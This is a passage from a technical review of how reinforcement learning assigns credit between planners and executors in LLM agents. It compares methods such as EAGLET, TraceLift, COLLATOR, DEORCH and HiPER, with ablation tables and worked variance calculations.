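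The formula scores some plans oddly. A plan that halves the length of a run gets a score of 0 if the executor would have completed the task without it. A plan that turns a success into a failure also gets 0, the same as a plan that makes no difference.

The comparison with no plan also adds less than it appears to, because GRPO already compares plans for the same task, and subtracting the same number from all of them wouldn't change their order. If two plans succeed 70% and 50% of the time and the executor alone succeeds 40% of the time, the gains are 30 and 10 points, and the plans are still 20 points apart. If a capable executor rescues all eight plans, they all get the same reward, and GRPO has no signal for which is better, with or without the correction. The rescue problem is then mostly that the rewards don't differ, and using a weaker executor that sometimes fails can make them differ.

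Si and colleagues' ablations, which remove or change one piece of the method at a time, fit this reading. The team tested the trained planners on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the executor.

| How the planner trained | Average score |
|---|---|
| No planner | 75.5 |
| Example plans only | 79.6 |
| Plus reward for the novice's score | 81.5 |
| Plus reward for the expert's gain | 80.0 |
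| Plus reward for the novice's gain | 82.7 |
| Plus reward for both gains (EAGLET) | 84.0 |

Training on the expert's gain alone was barely better than stopping after the example plans. Si and colleagues think this is because rewards from the expert were scarce and the expert could succeed even with poor plans. The differences among the better versions are small, and on this test of 274 tasks, one percentage point is about three tasks.

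The finished planner helped the novice it had trained with, and it also helped GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, which were not used in its training. The table gives average scores out of 100, without and with the planner's plans, for ScienceWorld (simulated school science experiments), ALFWorld and WebShop (a simulated online shop). The ScienceWorld tasks and ALFWorld rooms were new to the planner.

| Executor | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld | WebShop |
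|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.2 → 61.6 | 28.4 → 55.2 | 56.3 → 66.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.9 → 85.6 | 72.4 → 83.6 | 70.2 → 74.7 |
| GPT-5 | 88.2 → 90.1 | 83.6 → 90.7 | 75.3 → 80.1 |

The weakest executor gained the most, but even GPT-5, which is far larger than the planner, improved on all three benchmarks. On the two where Si and colleagues counted steps, GPT-5 also needed fewer, averaging 9.4 instead of 11.4.

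TraceLift, which Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) present in *Correct Is Not Enough*, measures the gain as a difference in success rates. The planner writes out reasoning for a maths or coding problem, and a frozen executor reads it and produces the answer. The executor tries the problem three times with the reasoning and three times without it. The difference between the two success rates is the uplift, and the planner's reward is

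0.5 × (final result) + 0.5 × (quality score) × (uplift).

The final result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The quality score, between 0 and 1, comes from a reward model that scores the reasoning without access to the answer. If the reasoning scores 0.8 and raises the executor's success from one run in three to all three, the uplift is 0.67 and the second term is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.67, or about 0.27. If the uplift is negative, a higher quality score increases the penalty, which may be useful because it discourages the planner from writing persuasive text that misleads the executor.

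Han and colleagues tested each part of the reward on coding problems with the model Qwen2.5-7B.

| Reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No training | 50.5% |
| Final result only | 52.3% |
| Final result and quality score, without uplift | 51.6% |
| Quality score × uplift only | 52.7% |
| Full reward | 54.9% |

Adding the quality score without uplift produced a slightly worse planner than using the final result alone, so reasoning that looks good to a judge doesn't necessarily help the executor. This is a reason for caution about having a model grade plans instead of running them. Across three model families, the full reward beat the final result alone by 0.8 to 4.5 points. Han and colleagues didn't test the final result plus uplift without the quality score, so we can't tell how much the extra runs would help on their own.

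### Editing one field of the plan

EAGLET and TraceLift give the whole plan a single score, but a plan can contain both good and bad decisions. *COLLATOR* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), first released as LEMON, tests one decision at a time. Its orchestrator writes a plan as a structured list of agents, each with a duty, a model size (7, 14 or 32 billion parameters) and a list of the other agents whose output it reads.

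After running a plan, COLLATOR makes one random edit. It deletes a link between two agents, replaces a specific duty with a generic one, or moves an agent down to the next smaller model. Then it runs the edited plan and compares the two rewards. Training makes the higher-scoring version of the edited field more likely. GRPO trains the rest of the plan using only the overall result.

In the semiconductor case, an edit might replace "find 2025 supply figures" with "research the topic". If the report gets worse, credit goes to the specific instruction, and the credit for choosing how many subagents to use doesn't change.

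COLLATOR saves every agent's output, so it re-runs only the edited agent and those that depend on it. The other agents' outputs are the same in both runs, so random variation in them can't distort the comparison. The edits added about 22% to the tokens used in training.

Chen and colleagues compared the full method with ordinary GRPO from the same starting point.

| Benchmark | Accuracy without edits | Accuracy with edits | Change in tokens used per task |
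|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 83.1% | 84.3% | −16% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 93.4% | 94.3% | −10% |
| AQuA (algebra questions) | 85.4% | 86.2% | −32% |

The accuracy gains are small, at two questions out of 254 on AQuA. The savings are larger, partly because all three kinds of edits remove something and the reward includes a bonus for using fewer tokens. This makes the comparisons well suited to finding links or large models that add too little to justify their use, but they can't show whether adding a missing link would have helped. The version without edits also trained on fewer runs. A fairer test would have given it the same number of extra runs, using whole plans.

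The result is sensitive to how much weight the edits get. When Chen and colleagues doubled that weight, accuracy fell to 78% on MMLU, 87% on GSM8K and 78% on AQuA, well below the accuracy from training without edits.

### Swapping in a better plan to find the weak part

Developers can also use re-runs to diagnose failures without training anything. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, gave web agents good plans and measured how often they still failed. They used 104 tasks from Mind2Web-Live, which agents carry out on live websites. One task is to find the nearest GameStop and set it as the home store.

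Experts had already marked the essential steps of each task. GPT-5-nano turned these into written plans of about three subgoals each, and the researchers corrected the plans by hand. The executor, also GPT-5-nano, read a text version of each page and could click, fill in forms, search Google or go directly to a web address.

With these human plans, the executor reached every subgoal in 38.5% of cases and succeeded at 36.4% of the tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded at 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 17.3%. About a third of GPT-5-nano's actions didn't change the page, and about a third of the addresses it tried to visit didn't exist. Plans that the model wrote for itself in a formal planning language worked almost as well as the human ones. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that execution is the main bottleneck.

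This is good evidence that giving these executors more human-like plans wouldn't fix most of their failures. But the executor wasn't necessarily to blame for the other 64%. In a further experiment, success rose substantially when the agent could revise its plan once after a subgoal failed, although the revised plans were less like the human ones. So the human plans may not have been the best ones for this executor, which could write a more practical plan once it had seen the site. The test measures how well the executor does with a particular plan, and it might do much better with the best one.

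Some of the improvement from replanning may also come from simply having another try. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), agents attempted each task with several styles of planning, and taking the best result for each task beat using any one style throughout. When the agents instead had three retries with the single strongest style, the gap shrank to less than three points in either direction. The advantage may therefore have come from the extra attempts rather than from matching the kind of plan to the task.

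The web results have other limits too. GPT-5-nano judged whether each task had succeeded, and it agreed with the researchers in 43 of the 50 cases they checked. All three executors were small, cheap models from 2025, and a stronger executor would probably succeed more often with the same plans.

The opposite swap is to give the plan to a nearly perfect executor, so that most of the remaining failures come from the plan. *LERa* (2025), a study of replanning for robots, includes such a test in three simulated environments, with executors following a fixed reference plan for each task. In two of the environments, they succeeded every time as long as nothing unexpected happened. In the third, ALFRED, they succeeded only about 75% of the time, because the plans did not allow for hidden objects. If the plan called for fetching a knife from one of several drawers, the executor might go to an empty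 one. It seems fair to blame the plan here, though an executor that could depart from the plan might have looked in the next drawer.

Removing the plan also gives the executor less text to read, which muddies the test. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) controlled for this with sham plans, much as a drug trial uses a placebo. In simulated customer service tasks for an online shop, the executor received either a real plan or the same number of words shuffled from the shop's policies. Real plans raised the success rate by 7.2 points over 265 matched comparisons, with a 90% interval from 1.2 to 13.4. Sham plans did about as well as no plan, so the extra text alone made little difference here. The benefit again varied with the executor. Kimi gained almost nothing, although other models with similar success rates gained a lot.

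### What a re-run requires

A developer can reset a simulated kitchen or a coding problem to its starting state, but not a real shop. As Zhang, Xu and Chen note, a refund or cancellation can remain in place even if a checker later rejects the agent's work. Live websites also change between runs, so when two plans produce different results, changes to the site may be partly responsible. A developer can test plans in a copy of the environment instead, but any judgment of the plan then depends on how accurate the copy is.

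Every additional run also needs a score. The tasks for EAGLET, TraceLift and COLLATOR all have automatic checks. If the only feedback is a user's rating, the user is unlikely to rate eight versions of the same report, so a reward model has to score the reports instead. Its mistakes then affect the comparison. For example, if it scores long reports too highly, a plan that only makes the report longer will seem to have helped.

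An altered plan may also put the executor in a situation it never trained on. An executor that has always worked from detailed plans may do badly with none, which would make almost any plan look valuable. It may also fail with an unfamiliar kind of plan that it could have learned to follow with some practice. The re-run measures how well the plan suits the executor as currently trained.

If the test uses a substitute executor, the choice of substitute can decide the result. When Si and colleagues replaced EAGLET's expert with one from a different model family, the score on ALFWorld fell from 84.0 to 82.5. They suggest that such models differ in how they respond to instructions as well as in skill, so the reward partly reflects one model's way of responding. In the running example, the ambitious plan would score better with a careful substitute, and plan A would score better with a careless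 one. The safest choice is the executor that will carry out the plans in practice, but it may be too expensive to run thousands of times. Si and colleagues left GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 out of training for that reason.

Even with the right executor, a single pair of runs is weak evidence. Suppose a developer tries plans A and B once each, and their success rates are 70% and 50%. In 50% of such pairs, both runs will end the same way, which doesn't show which plan is better. Only A will succeed in 35% of pairs and only B in 15%, so when the runs differ, they favour the worse plan 30% of the time. Comparing a run with a plan to a run without one has the same weakness. If a plan is useless and the executor succeeds 30% of the time with or without it, the executor will fail without the plan and succeed with it in 21% of pairs, and the planner will wrongly get credit for those successes.

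## How many executions does it take to judge a plan?

Running each plan several times and averaging the results makes one lucky run of a bad plan less likely to decide the comparison. The number of runs needed depends on how much of the variation in outcomes comes from the plan and how much from everything else.

Variance is the usual measure of that variation. It is the average squared distance from the mean, and for an outcome that is 1 for success and 0 for failure it equals p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. The law of total variance splits it into two parts:

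total variance = variance between the plans' values + average variance among runs of the same plan.

In the running example, the planner picks equally often between plan A, which succeeds 70% of the time, and plan B, which succeeds 50% of the time. Overall, 60% of runs succeed, so the total variance in outcomes is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Each plan's success rate is 0.1 away from the average, so the variance between plans is 0.1² = 0.01. The variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 within plan A and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 within plan B, which averages to 0.23. The choice of plan therefore accounts for 0.01 of the 0.24, or about 4%. By the same method, the executor's care or carelessness accounts for another 10%, and the remaining 85% or so is luck.

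The plan still matters, but a single outcome says very little about which plan is better.

### What repeated runs buy

If the executor carries out the same plan K times, the average result still centres on the plan's value, and the noise around it shrinks:

variance of the average = p(1 − p) / K.

The typical error is the square root of this, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. With eight runs each, the typical error in the difference between A and B is 24 points, still more than the true difference of 20. The table gives the chance of each result when a developer compares the two averages.

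| Runs of each plan | A does better | Tie | B does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 50% | 15% |
| 4 | 60% | 24% | 17% |
| 8 | 72% | 14% | 14% |
| 16 | 84% | 7% | 9% |
| 32 | 94% | 3% | 4% |

The first few extra runs mostly break ties. Going from one run to eight doubles the chance that A wins, but the worse plan still scores higher about one time in seven. If the plans were only ten points apart, the developer would need roughly four times as many runs for the same reliability.

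A more reliable executor makes plans easier to tell apart. In the example, the choice of plan would account for 12% of the variance if the executor were always careful, but only 1% if it were always careless. With the careless executor, it would take about 13 times as many runs to tell A from B equally reliably.

In *SCRIBE*, Jiang and Ferraro (2026) looked for a similar effect while training small language models to solve maths problems and use tools. One model both plans and executes. To measure how reliably it executed, they had it attempt each subgoal 64 times and used its success rate, p, to calculate the variance of a single attempt, p(1 − p). They also ran five to seven candidate plans per problem, five times each. They classed a plan as workable if at least half of its runs succeeded and as unworkable if none did, and discarded the rest.

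These runs measured progress and were not used in training. Qwen3-4B completed more of its subgoals, rising from 78% to 88% in maths and from 46% to 61% in tool use. The model also preferred the workable plan to the unworkable one in more pairs, rising from 85% to 89% in maths and from 69% to 75% in tool use, although the reward never scored whole plans. Jiang and Ferraro think that steadier execution made good and bad plans easier to tell apart, which improved planning.

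That may be right, but part of the evidence follows from how they define separability. It is the average success rate of workable plans minus that of unworkable plans. Unworkable plans have a measured success rate of zero by definition, so separability rises whenever the workable plans succeed more often. Five runs also give only a rough classification. Plan B would count as workable half the time, and a plan that succeeds in 20% of runs would count as unworkable a third of the time.

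### More plans or more runs of each?

With a fixed budget, repeating one plan means trying fewer others. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, work out a similar trade-off for benchmarks in which an agent attempts each task several times. Their formula also applies to plans. If a developer draws M plans at random and runs each K times, the variance of the overall average is

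(variance between plans) / M + (average variance within a plan) / (M × K).

Running the same plans more times shrinks only the second term. If the total number of runs, M × K, is fixed, the second term is fixed too, but the first still falls as M rises. So the best way to estimate a planner's average performance is to run as many different plans as possible, once each.

Choosing one plan to keep is a different problem. Suppose each new plan is equally likely to be as good as A or as weak as B. The developer can do at most 16 runs and keeps the plan with the best average, breaking ties at random.

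| Plans tried | Runs of each | Chance of keeping a good plan |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 58% |
| 8 | 2 | 66% |
| 4 | 4 | 69% |
| 2 | 8 | 65% |
| 1 | 16 | 50% |

With one run each, about ten plans succeed, and the developer has no basis for choosing among them. With only two plans, there is a one in four chance that both are weak. The best number of plans here is somewhere in between.

Training is closer to estimating an average. Each update combines small adjustments from many plans, so a good plan's bad luck tends to cancel out another plan's good luck. In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, spreading a fixed number of runs over as many plans as possible is at least as accurate as repeating fewer plans, as long as writing plans takes little compute. This is a reason not to repeat plans merely to reduce noise for the planner. There is a stronger case for repeating them when a lower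 level of the agent is also learning, because the developer can then compare several attempts at the same plan.

### Sampling at two levels

*Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (Wu and Lu, 2026) uses this kind of comparison in a system called DEORCH. Its planner, a version of Qwen3-8B, first decomposes the task into subtasks. It then writes a collaboration plan specifying how to handle each subtask, for example with a single worker, a debate, or one worker whose answer others review. A separate program, the matcher, selects which of six frozen language models to use.

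For each training question, the planner writes eight decompositions and then eight collaboration plans for each of them, and the system runs all 64 combinations once. If Q(j, l) is the result of collaboration plan l under decomposition j, the decomposition's advantage is

A_dec(j) = (average of Q over the plans under j) − (average of Q over all 64 runs).

The collaboration plan's advantage is

A_op(j, l) = R(j, l) − (average of R over the plans under j).

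R is the result after a small penalty for calls to workers, Q × e^(−0.01c), where c is the number of calls. A success that takes five calls scores 0.95, and one that takes ten scores 0.90. A failure scores 0, so the planner can't gain by failing with fewer calls.

In a simple example without the penalty, two decompositions have four collaboration plans each. Three of the four runs succeed under the first decomposition and one of four under the second, so the overall average reward is 0.5. With a single shared reward, the failed run under the first decomposition would give both the decomposition and the collaboration plan −0.5. DEORCH instead gives the decomposition +0.25, because it usually works, and the collaboration plan −0.75, because the other three plans succeeded with the same decomposition.

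Wu and Lu added the parts of their method one at a time and tested each version on eight benchmarks, which include maths, coding and scheduling.

| Version | Average score | Worker calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Both decisions in one pass, shared reward | 48.5 | 6.3 |
| Two stages, shared reward | 49.2 | 7.3 |
| Plus information on how well the workers suit each subtask | 49.6 | 7.5 |
| Plus separate advantages | 51.9 | 7.8 |
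| Plus the cost penalty (full DEORCH) | 51.5 | 5.4 |

Separate advantages brought the largest gain, from 49.6 to 51.9, and every version trained on the same number of runs, so extra data can't explain it. But the test introduced both advantages together, so it doesn't show which one helped. Most of the finished planner's ability seems to lie in how it decomposes tasks. When Wu and Lu kept its decompositions but gave every subtask to a single worker, it still scored 50.4 with only 1.7 calls per task.

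They also trained a planner with counterfactual edits like COLLATOR's, using the same budget, and it scored 49.2 against DEORCH's 51.5. But the two planners differed in more than how credit was assigned, because the one trained with edits made both decisions in one pass and had no information about how well the workers suited each subtask. Comparing each method with its own starting point is fairer. Edits added 0.7 points to the one-pass planner with a shared reward, while separate advantages added 2.3 points to the two-stage planner. This still favours nested sampling, though less decisively.

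DEORCH's score also dropped only slightly with new workers. When Wu and Lu replaced its six workers with four new ones, the score fell from 51.5 to 50.2. CONDUCTOR, an earlier orchestrator that learns which worker to assign to each subtask, fell from 44.0 to 40.9, even though the best new worker was slightly better than the best old one, because CONDUCTOR had learned to plan for particular executors. But DEORCH's advantage here comes mainly from its matcher, which tests every new worker on about 56,000 questions before using it, so the result is weak evidence about nested sampling.

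Sampling at two levels can't help when every run fails. If a plan succeeds 1% of the time, there is a 53% chance that 64 runs all fail, which makes every advantage zero. Wu and Lu met this problem on TravelPlanner, a benchmark where their workers almost never produced a fully acceptable trip. They trained with a reward that gave partial credit for each kind of requirement the trip satisfied.

### From two planning decisions to plan and execution

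Both of DEORCH's levels belong to the planner, and the workers don't learn. Each collaboration plan runs only once, so comparing two collaboration plans means comparing single runs. The average for a decomposition covers eight runs, but these differ in their collaboration plans as well as in executor noise.

To divide credit between a planner and an executor, a developer would put the whole plan on the upper level and repeated executions of it on the lower:

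planner's advantage = average result of this plan − average result of all plans

executor's advantage = result of this run − average result of this plan.

With enough runs, a failed run of plan A gives the planner 70 − 60 = +10 points and the executor 0 − 70 = −70. In the earlier calculation from the full table, 20 of those 70 lost points were due to carelessness and 50 to luck. Nested sampling can't separate the two in a single run, because it doesn't measure whether the executor was careful. The executor learns to take care only because careless runs of the same plan fail more often. If the executor is frozen, the developer needs only the planner's advantage and has less reason to repeat each plan.

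*MoRSE* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains something close to this, with real execution on the lower level. A router chooses which small sets of extra weights, called experts, a language model uses for a subtask, and the model then writes code. For each subtask, the system samples several choices of experts and several attempts with each choice. Each choice's average score is used to train the router, and differences in score between attempts with the same choice are used to train the experts. Simple checks score every attempt, so the method doesn't have to work back from the final outcome.

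The paper proves that this removes the variance between the router's choices from the experts' training signal and leaves the expected update unchanged. In the running example, that variance is 0.01 out of a total of 0.24, so the executor would train with only 4% less variance. The benefit is greater when plans differ a lot, because a shared reward then mostly reflects which plan the executor received.

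In tests with Qwen3-4B, 86% of the generated programs ran when the router and experts had separate advantages, compared with 74% when they shared one. But a simpler system with no router reached 83% with ordinary GRPO. Much of the 12-point gain therefore came from fixing a problem the router had created.

### Branching in the middle of a task

In a long task, the planner makes many decisions, and restarting the task to test each one would waste most of the work. In *E3-ORCH*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) train an orchestrator that repeatedly sets an intermediate objective, called a milestone, and writes a plan to reach it. During training, the system picks one of these decisions from a finished run, keeps everything before it and regenerates everything after it. It can replace both the milestone and its plan, or only the plan.

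The alternatives start from the same situation, so earlier luck can't make one look better than another, though later luck still can. The orchestrator scored higher with this branching than with separate complete runs: 52.3 versus 48.8 on maths, 66.5 versus 62.3 on simulated household and shopping tasks, and 14.2 versus 10.0 on research questions.

Branching at random leaves some decisions with many continuations and others with one or two, and under a plain average, one success in one run ranks above seven in eight. Liu and colleagues therefore base a decision's reward on the strength of the evidence that it is better than a decision that failed in all of the same number of runs. Their formula gives a reward of 0.83 for one success in one run, 0.99 for four in eight, and almost exactly 1 for eight in eight. Using the plain average instead lowered scores by 1.7 to 3.3 points.

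This reward is good at separating plans that sometimes work from plans that never do, which is useful on hard tasks, but it doesn't estimate a plan's value. A plan that works half the time and has many runs scores higher than one that succeeded in its only run, and almost as high as one that never fails. The reward would therefore be much less useful for choosing between A and B.

A developer can also learn more from existing runs. *Reason in Chains, Learn in Trees* (Li, Tang and Lan, 2026) merges steps from different runs if the agent has made the same changes to its environment so far and would choose its next action in nearly the same way. If k runs share a step, that step's advantage is averaged over all k, which reduces its variance to 1/k, assuming the runs continue independently. A developer could also merge plans that give the same instructions in different words. But merging plans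 that only look alike, such as "find 2025 supply figures" and "research the semiconductor shortage", would produce an average that doesn't accurately describe either plan.

### Using a cheaper executor

Instead of replacing runs with a learned critic's predictions, a developer can make each run faster. In *ProAct*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to play puzzle games, and the model took three to six seconds per move. To judge a move, they had a program play randomly from that point many times and averaged the scores. In 2048, a game about merging numbered tiles, the random player can finish more than 1,000 games in under three seconds.

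Using more random continuations per position helped in the game 2048. Training with ten worked less well than counting only the points each move scored immediately, while training with 100 or 1,000 worked better. In Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets, ten continuations worked better than 100 or 1,000. Yu and colleagues suggest that random play so rarely solves a Sokoban puzzle that the few successes barely affect an average over many continuations.

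That can't be the whole explanation, because averaging more runs reduces the noise without changing the expected gap between two moves. The model may have learned more precisely from the larger samples which moves suit a random player. A random player is the wrong executor, because its average measures what a move is worth when random moves follow it. In 2048, a position that is good for a random player is probably often good for a skilled one, but in Sokoban, a good position may be worth nothing to a player who can't carry out the next ten moves.

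The same can happen with plans. The ambitious plan from the earlier example does worse than plan A with the real executor (57.5% against 70%) but beats it by five points with an always-careful stand-in. A comparison based on 1,000 runs of each plan with the stand-in will favor the ambitious plan virtually every time. Eight runs of each plan with the real executor would put A ahead about 60% of the time and behind about 22% of the time, so the result is noisy but more likely to favor the better plan than the worse one.

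A stand-in executor only has to rank plans in the same order as the real one, even if their success rates differ. A developer can check this by running both executors on a small sample of plans before relying on the stand-in.

### Who scores the extra runs?

DEORCH could use 64 runs per question because programs checked the results. Its training took about 410,000 runs. At five minutes per run, a person would need about 34,000 hours, or 17 years of full-time work, to read and rate them, so a reward model would have to score nearly all of them.

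Some of the reward model's mistakes do little harm. Suppose it mislabels 10% of successes and 10% of failures, whichever plan produced them. Plan A then scores 66% and plan B 50%, so plan A still ranks first, but the gap shrinks from 20 points to 16. About 60% more runs would make up for the smaller gap.

Reward model mistakes that depend on the plan are worse, because extra runs reduce noise but don't remove bias. Suppose plan A succeeds 70% of the time and plan B 50%, but B leads to long, confident reports. If the reward model accepts half of B's failures as successes and judges A's reports correctly, B scores 75% on average and A 70%. With one run of each, B scores higher 22.5% of the time and A 17.5%. With 1,000 runs of each, B scores higher about 99% of the time.

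SCRIBE's training depends on a similar judge, GPT-5-mini, which scores each completed subgoal from 0 to 3 against a checklist for that kind of work. To test its consistency, Jiang and Ferraro had it score 20 fixed examples of each type of task five times during training, and only two examples ever received a different score. They also checked 100 scores by hand and found no systematic disagreement. Consistent scores can still be wrong, because a judge may make the same mistake every time. The hand check is better evidence, but 100 examples could easily miss a fault that affects only one unusual kind of plan.

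Their results also depended heavily on the weight given to the judge. The best version based 30% of the reward on the judge's scores and 70% on the final answer, and solved 96% of the problems on MATH500, a maths benchmark. With those weights reversed, the model solved 83%, down from 89% before training.

Jiang and Ferraro correct the judge by checking how often each score goes with success on the whole task. If subgoals with a score of 2 lead to success as often as those with a 3, the system raises the 2s. This requires knowing which runs succeeded, and if only people can determine that, the correction can use only the runs they have rated. It would make sense to have people rate a random sample of runs for each kind of plan, rather than only the final reports that users happen to see, and to measure the difference between the reward model's average and theirs.

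Averaging also preserves any weakness the executor shows in every run. If the subagents in the semiconductor example can't open PDF files, a plan that sends them to company reports will fail every time. The average score of zero is correct for this executor, so the planner should avoid such plans unless the executor changes. But the plan may still be sound, and only a run with a different executor could show whether it is.

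## Can a learned critic judge a subgoal without extra runs?

A developer who has already run an agent thousands of times can use those runs to train a subgoal critic, a model that predicts how new subgoals will turn out. The critic can score a subgoal as soon as the planner proposes it, using one pass through a neural network, whereas DEORCH needed 64 runs per question.

A critic can predict two different things about a subgoal. Feasibility is the chance that this executor reaches the subgoal in the time it has. Worth is the chance that the whole task succeeds once the executor has reached it. Together they give the subgoal's value:

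value = F × W + (1 − F) × M

F is the feasibility, W is the worth, and M is the chance that the task succeeds even though the executor missed the subgoal. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general version, which adds the reward collected on the way to the subgoal to the reward expected from wherever the executor ends up. The paper points out that many planning methods assume the executor will reach any subgoal the planner can propose, which amounts to setting F to 1.

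Suppose the planner in the semiconductor example picks each of three subgoals equally often, and the task succeeds 5% of the time when the executor misses its subgoal. The advantages below are in percentage points.

| Subgoal | Feasibility | Worth | Value | Planner's advantage | Executor's advantage if it succeeds | Executor's advantage if it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get chipmakers' confidential 2025 figures | 2% | 95% | 7% | −17 | +88 | −2 |
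| Collect articles on the 2021 car-chip crisis | 95% | 5% | 5% | −19 | 0 | 0 |
| Find published 2025 supply figures | 80% | 75% | 61% | +37 | +14 | −56 |

The executor receives almost no blame for failing to get the confidential figures, because hardly any run gets them, and no credit for collecting the 2021 articles, because they don't help. If the executor fails to find the published figures, it gets −56, while the planner still gets +37 for choosing a sound subgoal.

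The value column alone doesn't distinguish an unreachable subgoal from a useless one, since the confidential figures and the 2021 articles score about the same. A planner trained with a frozen executor should avoid both, so it doesn't need the distinction, but a developer deciding what to improve does. A subagent with better access to company data might make the confidential figures a good subgoal, but no subagent could use the 2021 articles to answer a question about 2025.

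The two predictions also need different data. A run with ten subgoals can provide ten examples of reaching or missing a subgoal, but only one rating of the final report. A critic can therefore learn to predict feasibility from far fewer runs, as long as someone or something can check whether the executor reached each subgoal. This check is easy for "go to the elevator" but hard for "research the topic".

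### From robot skills to language agents

Feasibility scores come from robotics and game-playing research, where a goal-conditioned value function takes a situation and a goal and predicts future reward. If reaching the goal earns 1 and everything else earns 0, the prediction is the chance of reaching the goal. Researchers often train these functions with hindsight relabelling, which treats the place where a run ended as if it had been the goal. If a robot aims for the kitchen but ends up in the hall, the run becomes a successful example of reaching the hall.

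A plan usually needs several steps to succeed one after another. Agia, Migimatsu and colleagues (2022), in *STAP*, worked on robots that combine separately trained skills, such as picking up a hook and using it to pull a block closer. A task planner supplies the order of the skills, and STAP chooses how to perform each one. Every skill has its own critic, Q, which predicts the chance that the skill succeeds, and a learned model predicts the situation that each skill leaves for the next. STAP looks for the actions that maximise the product

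Q₁(s₁, a₁) × Q₂(s₂, a₂) × … × Q_H(s_H, a_H),

where s is the predicted situation before each skill, a is the way the robot performs it, and H is the number of skills. If the robot grips the hook in a way that leaves the block out of reach, picking up the hook scores well but pulling the block scores badly, so the product is low.

Agia and colleagues use a ten-skill plan to show why adding the scores would be misleading. Nine skills that always succeed and one that always fails add up to 9, and so do ten skills that each succeed 90% of the time. But the first plan never works, while the second works 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If the failing skill had a 5% chance of success instead, the worse plan would have the higher sum, 9.05 to 9.

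STAP's critics measure only feasibility, so the task planner must choose skills that serve the goal. SayCan, which Ahn and colleagues at Google presented in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), uses a language model to estimate how useful each skill would be. It multiplies the probability the language model gives a skill as the next step by the skill's value in the current situation. Suppose a robot has to clean up a spill, and the language model gives 60% to "pick up the sponge" and 30% to "go to the counter". If no sponge is in view, the value of picking one up might be 0.1 and the value of going to the counter 0.9. The scores are then 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot goes to the counter first.

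The language model's probability is a guess, based on its training text, at how useful a step is. SayCan can reject a step that the robot can't carry out, but it doesn't learn from failed tasks that an easy and plausible step is useless.

ArCHer (Zhou and colleagues, 2024) trains a critic for language agents that act over many turns. The critic predicts the eventual reward after each whole turn, such as a complete message or command, and this prediction is used to train the policy that picks the individual tokens. This helps to find the turn that mattered, but it doesn't separate a bad plan from a bad search, because ArCHer's two levels are turns and tokens.

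### HiPER's two critics

Peng and colleagues built that separation into HiPER, which uses a single language model. At every turn, the model writes KEEP or SWITCH, then the current subgoal, then an action. After KEEP it copies the old subgoal, and after SWITCH it chooses a new one. In one simulated household task, it set the subgoal "find and cool a cup" and kept it while checking three countertops. Once it had a cup, it switched to a new subgoal and went to the fridge. The turns spent on one subgoal form a segment.

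HiPER uses two critics to predict the final result of the task. The high-level critic, V_high(s), predicts it when the model is about to choose a subgoal in situation s. The low-level critic, V_low(s, o), predicts it when the model is already pursuing subgoal o. Both critics are outputs of one network, so HiPER uses only about 0.8% more memory than an ordinary single-critic method.

In the simplest case, with no reward until the end and no discount for delay, each advantage is the change from one prediction to the next:

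action's advantage = V_low at the next turn − V_low now

subgoal's advantage = V_high at the next choice of subgoal − V_high at this choice.

For the last action in a segment, HiPER uses V_high at the next choice in place of V_low at the next turn, which links the two levels. After the last segment, it uses the actual result.

Suppose the predicted chance of success is 60% before the model chooses a subgoal and 70% after it chooses "find a cup". The model looks in an empty cabinet, which lowers the prediction to 65%. It then finds a cup, and the prediction is 80% just before it chooses its next subgoal. The two actions get credit of −5 and +15 points, and the subgoal gets 80 − 60 = +20.

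HiPER's full formulas also add later changes in the prediction, with weights that shrink by a factor λ at each step. For an action, this sum stops at the end of the segment, so if the model later puts the cup in the wrong cabinet, the actions that found the cup keep their credit.

The planner's signal is noisier. Its advantage was +20 points, but choosing the subgoal raised the chance of success by only ten, from 60% to 70%. The other ten came from the search going well. The effects of good and bad searches cancel out over many runs, but the advantage from a single run still includes this executor noise. Peng and colleagues could have removed it by using the difference between the two critics, 70 − 60, but any error in either critic would then have directly affected the planner's training.

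The decision to switch does use that difference:

switch advantage = (q − β) × [V_high(s) − V_low(s, old subgoal)],

where q is 1 for SWITCH and 0 for KEEP, and β is the probability that the model switches. If a new subgoal would raise the predicted chance of success from 72% to 80% and the model switches a quarter of the time, switching earns 0.75 × 8 = +6 points and keeping earns −0.25 × 8 = −2.

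Neither critic predicts whether the model will reach a subgoal. When V_low is low, the subgoal might be unreachable or useless, and HiPER trains the model to avoid it either way.

### How much noise the critics remove

Peng and colleagues prove that the advantage of an action under HiPER never has more variance than the advantage from a "flat" method, whose critic is given only the situation, not the subgoal. This is because HiPER's low-level critic is also given the subgoal, so differences between subgoals no longer look like differences between actions, and because a prediction at the end of the segment replaces everything that happens afterwards.

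The second effect can be large. Suppose the executor reaches its subgoal half the time, and the task succeeds 80% of the time after a hit and 40% after a miss. If the executor is judged by the final result, its signal has a variance of 0.24, most of which comes from luck after the subgoal. If it is judged by an exact critic's value at the end of the segment, either 0.8 or 0.4, the variance is 0.04, a sixth as much.

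The proof assumes that both critics are exactly right, that the runs come from the current policy, and that λ is 1. In the experiments, λ was 0.95 and the critics learned from the same runs as the model. The assumptions also favour HiPER, because with λ at 1 the flat method relies on the final result, whereas in practice it too could use an exact critic's predictions to reduce noise. The theorem doesn't cover the planner's advantage, which under the same assumptions is the final result minus V_high and so includes all the luck in the rest of the run.

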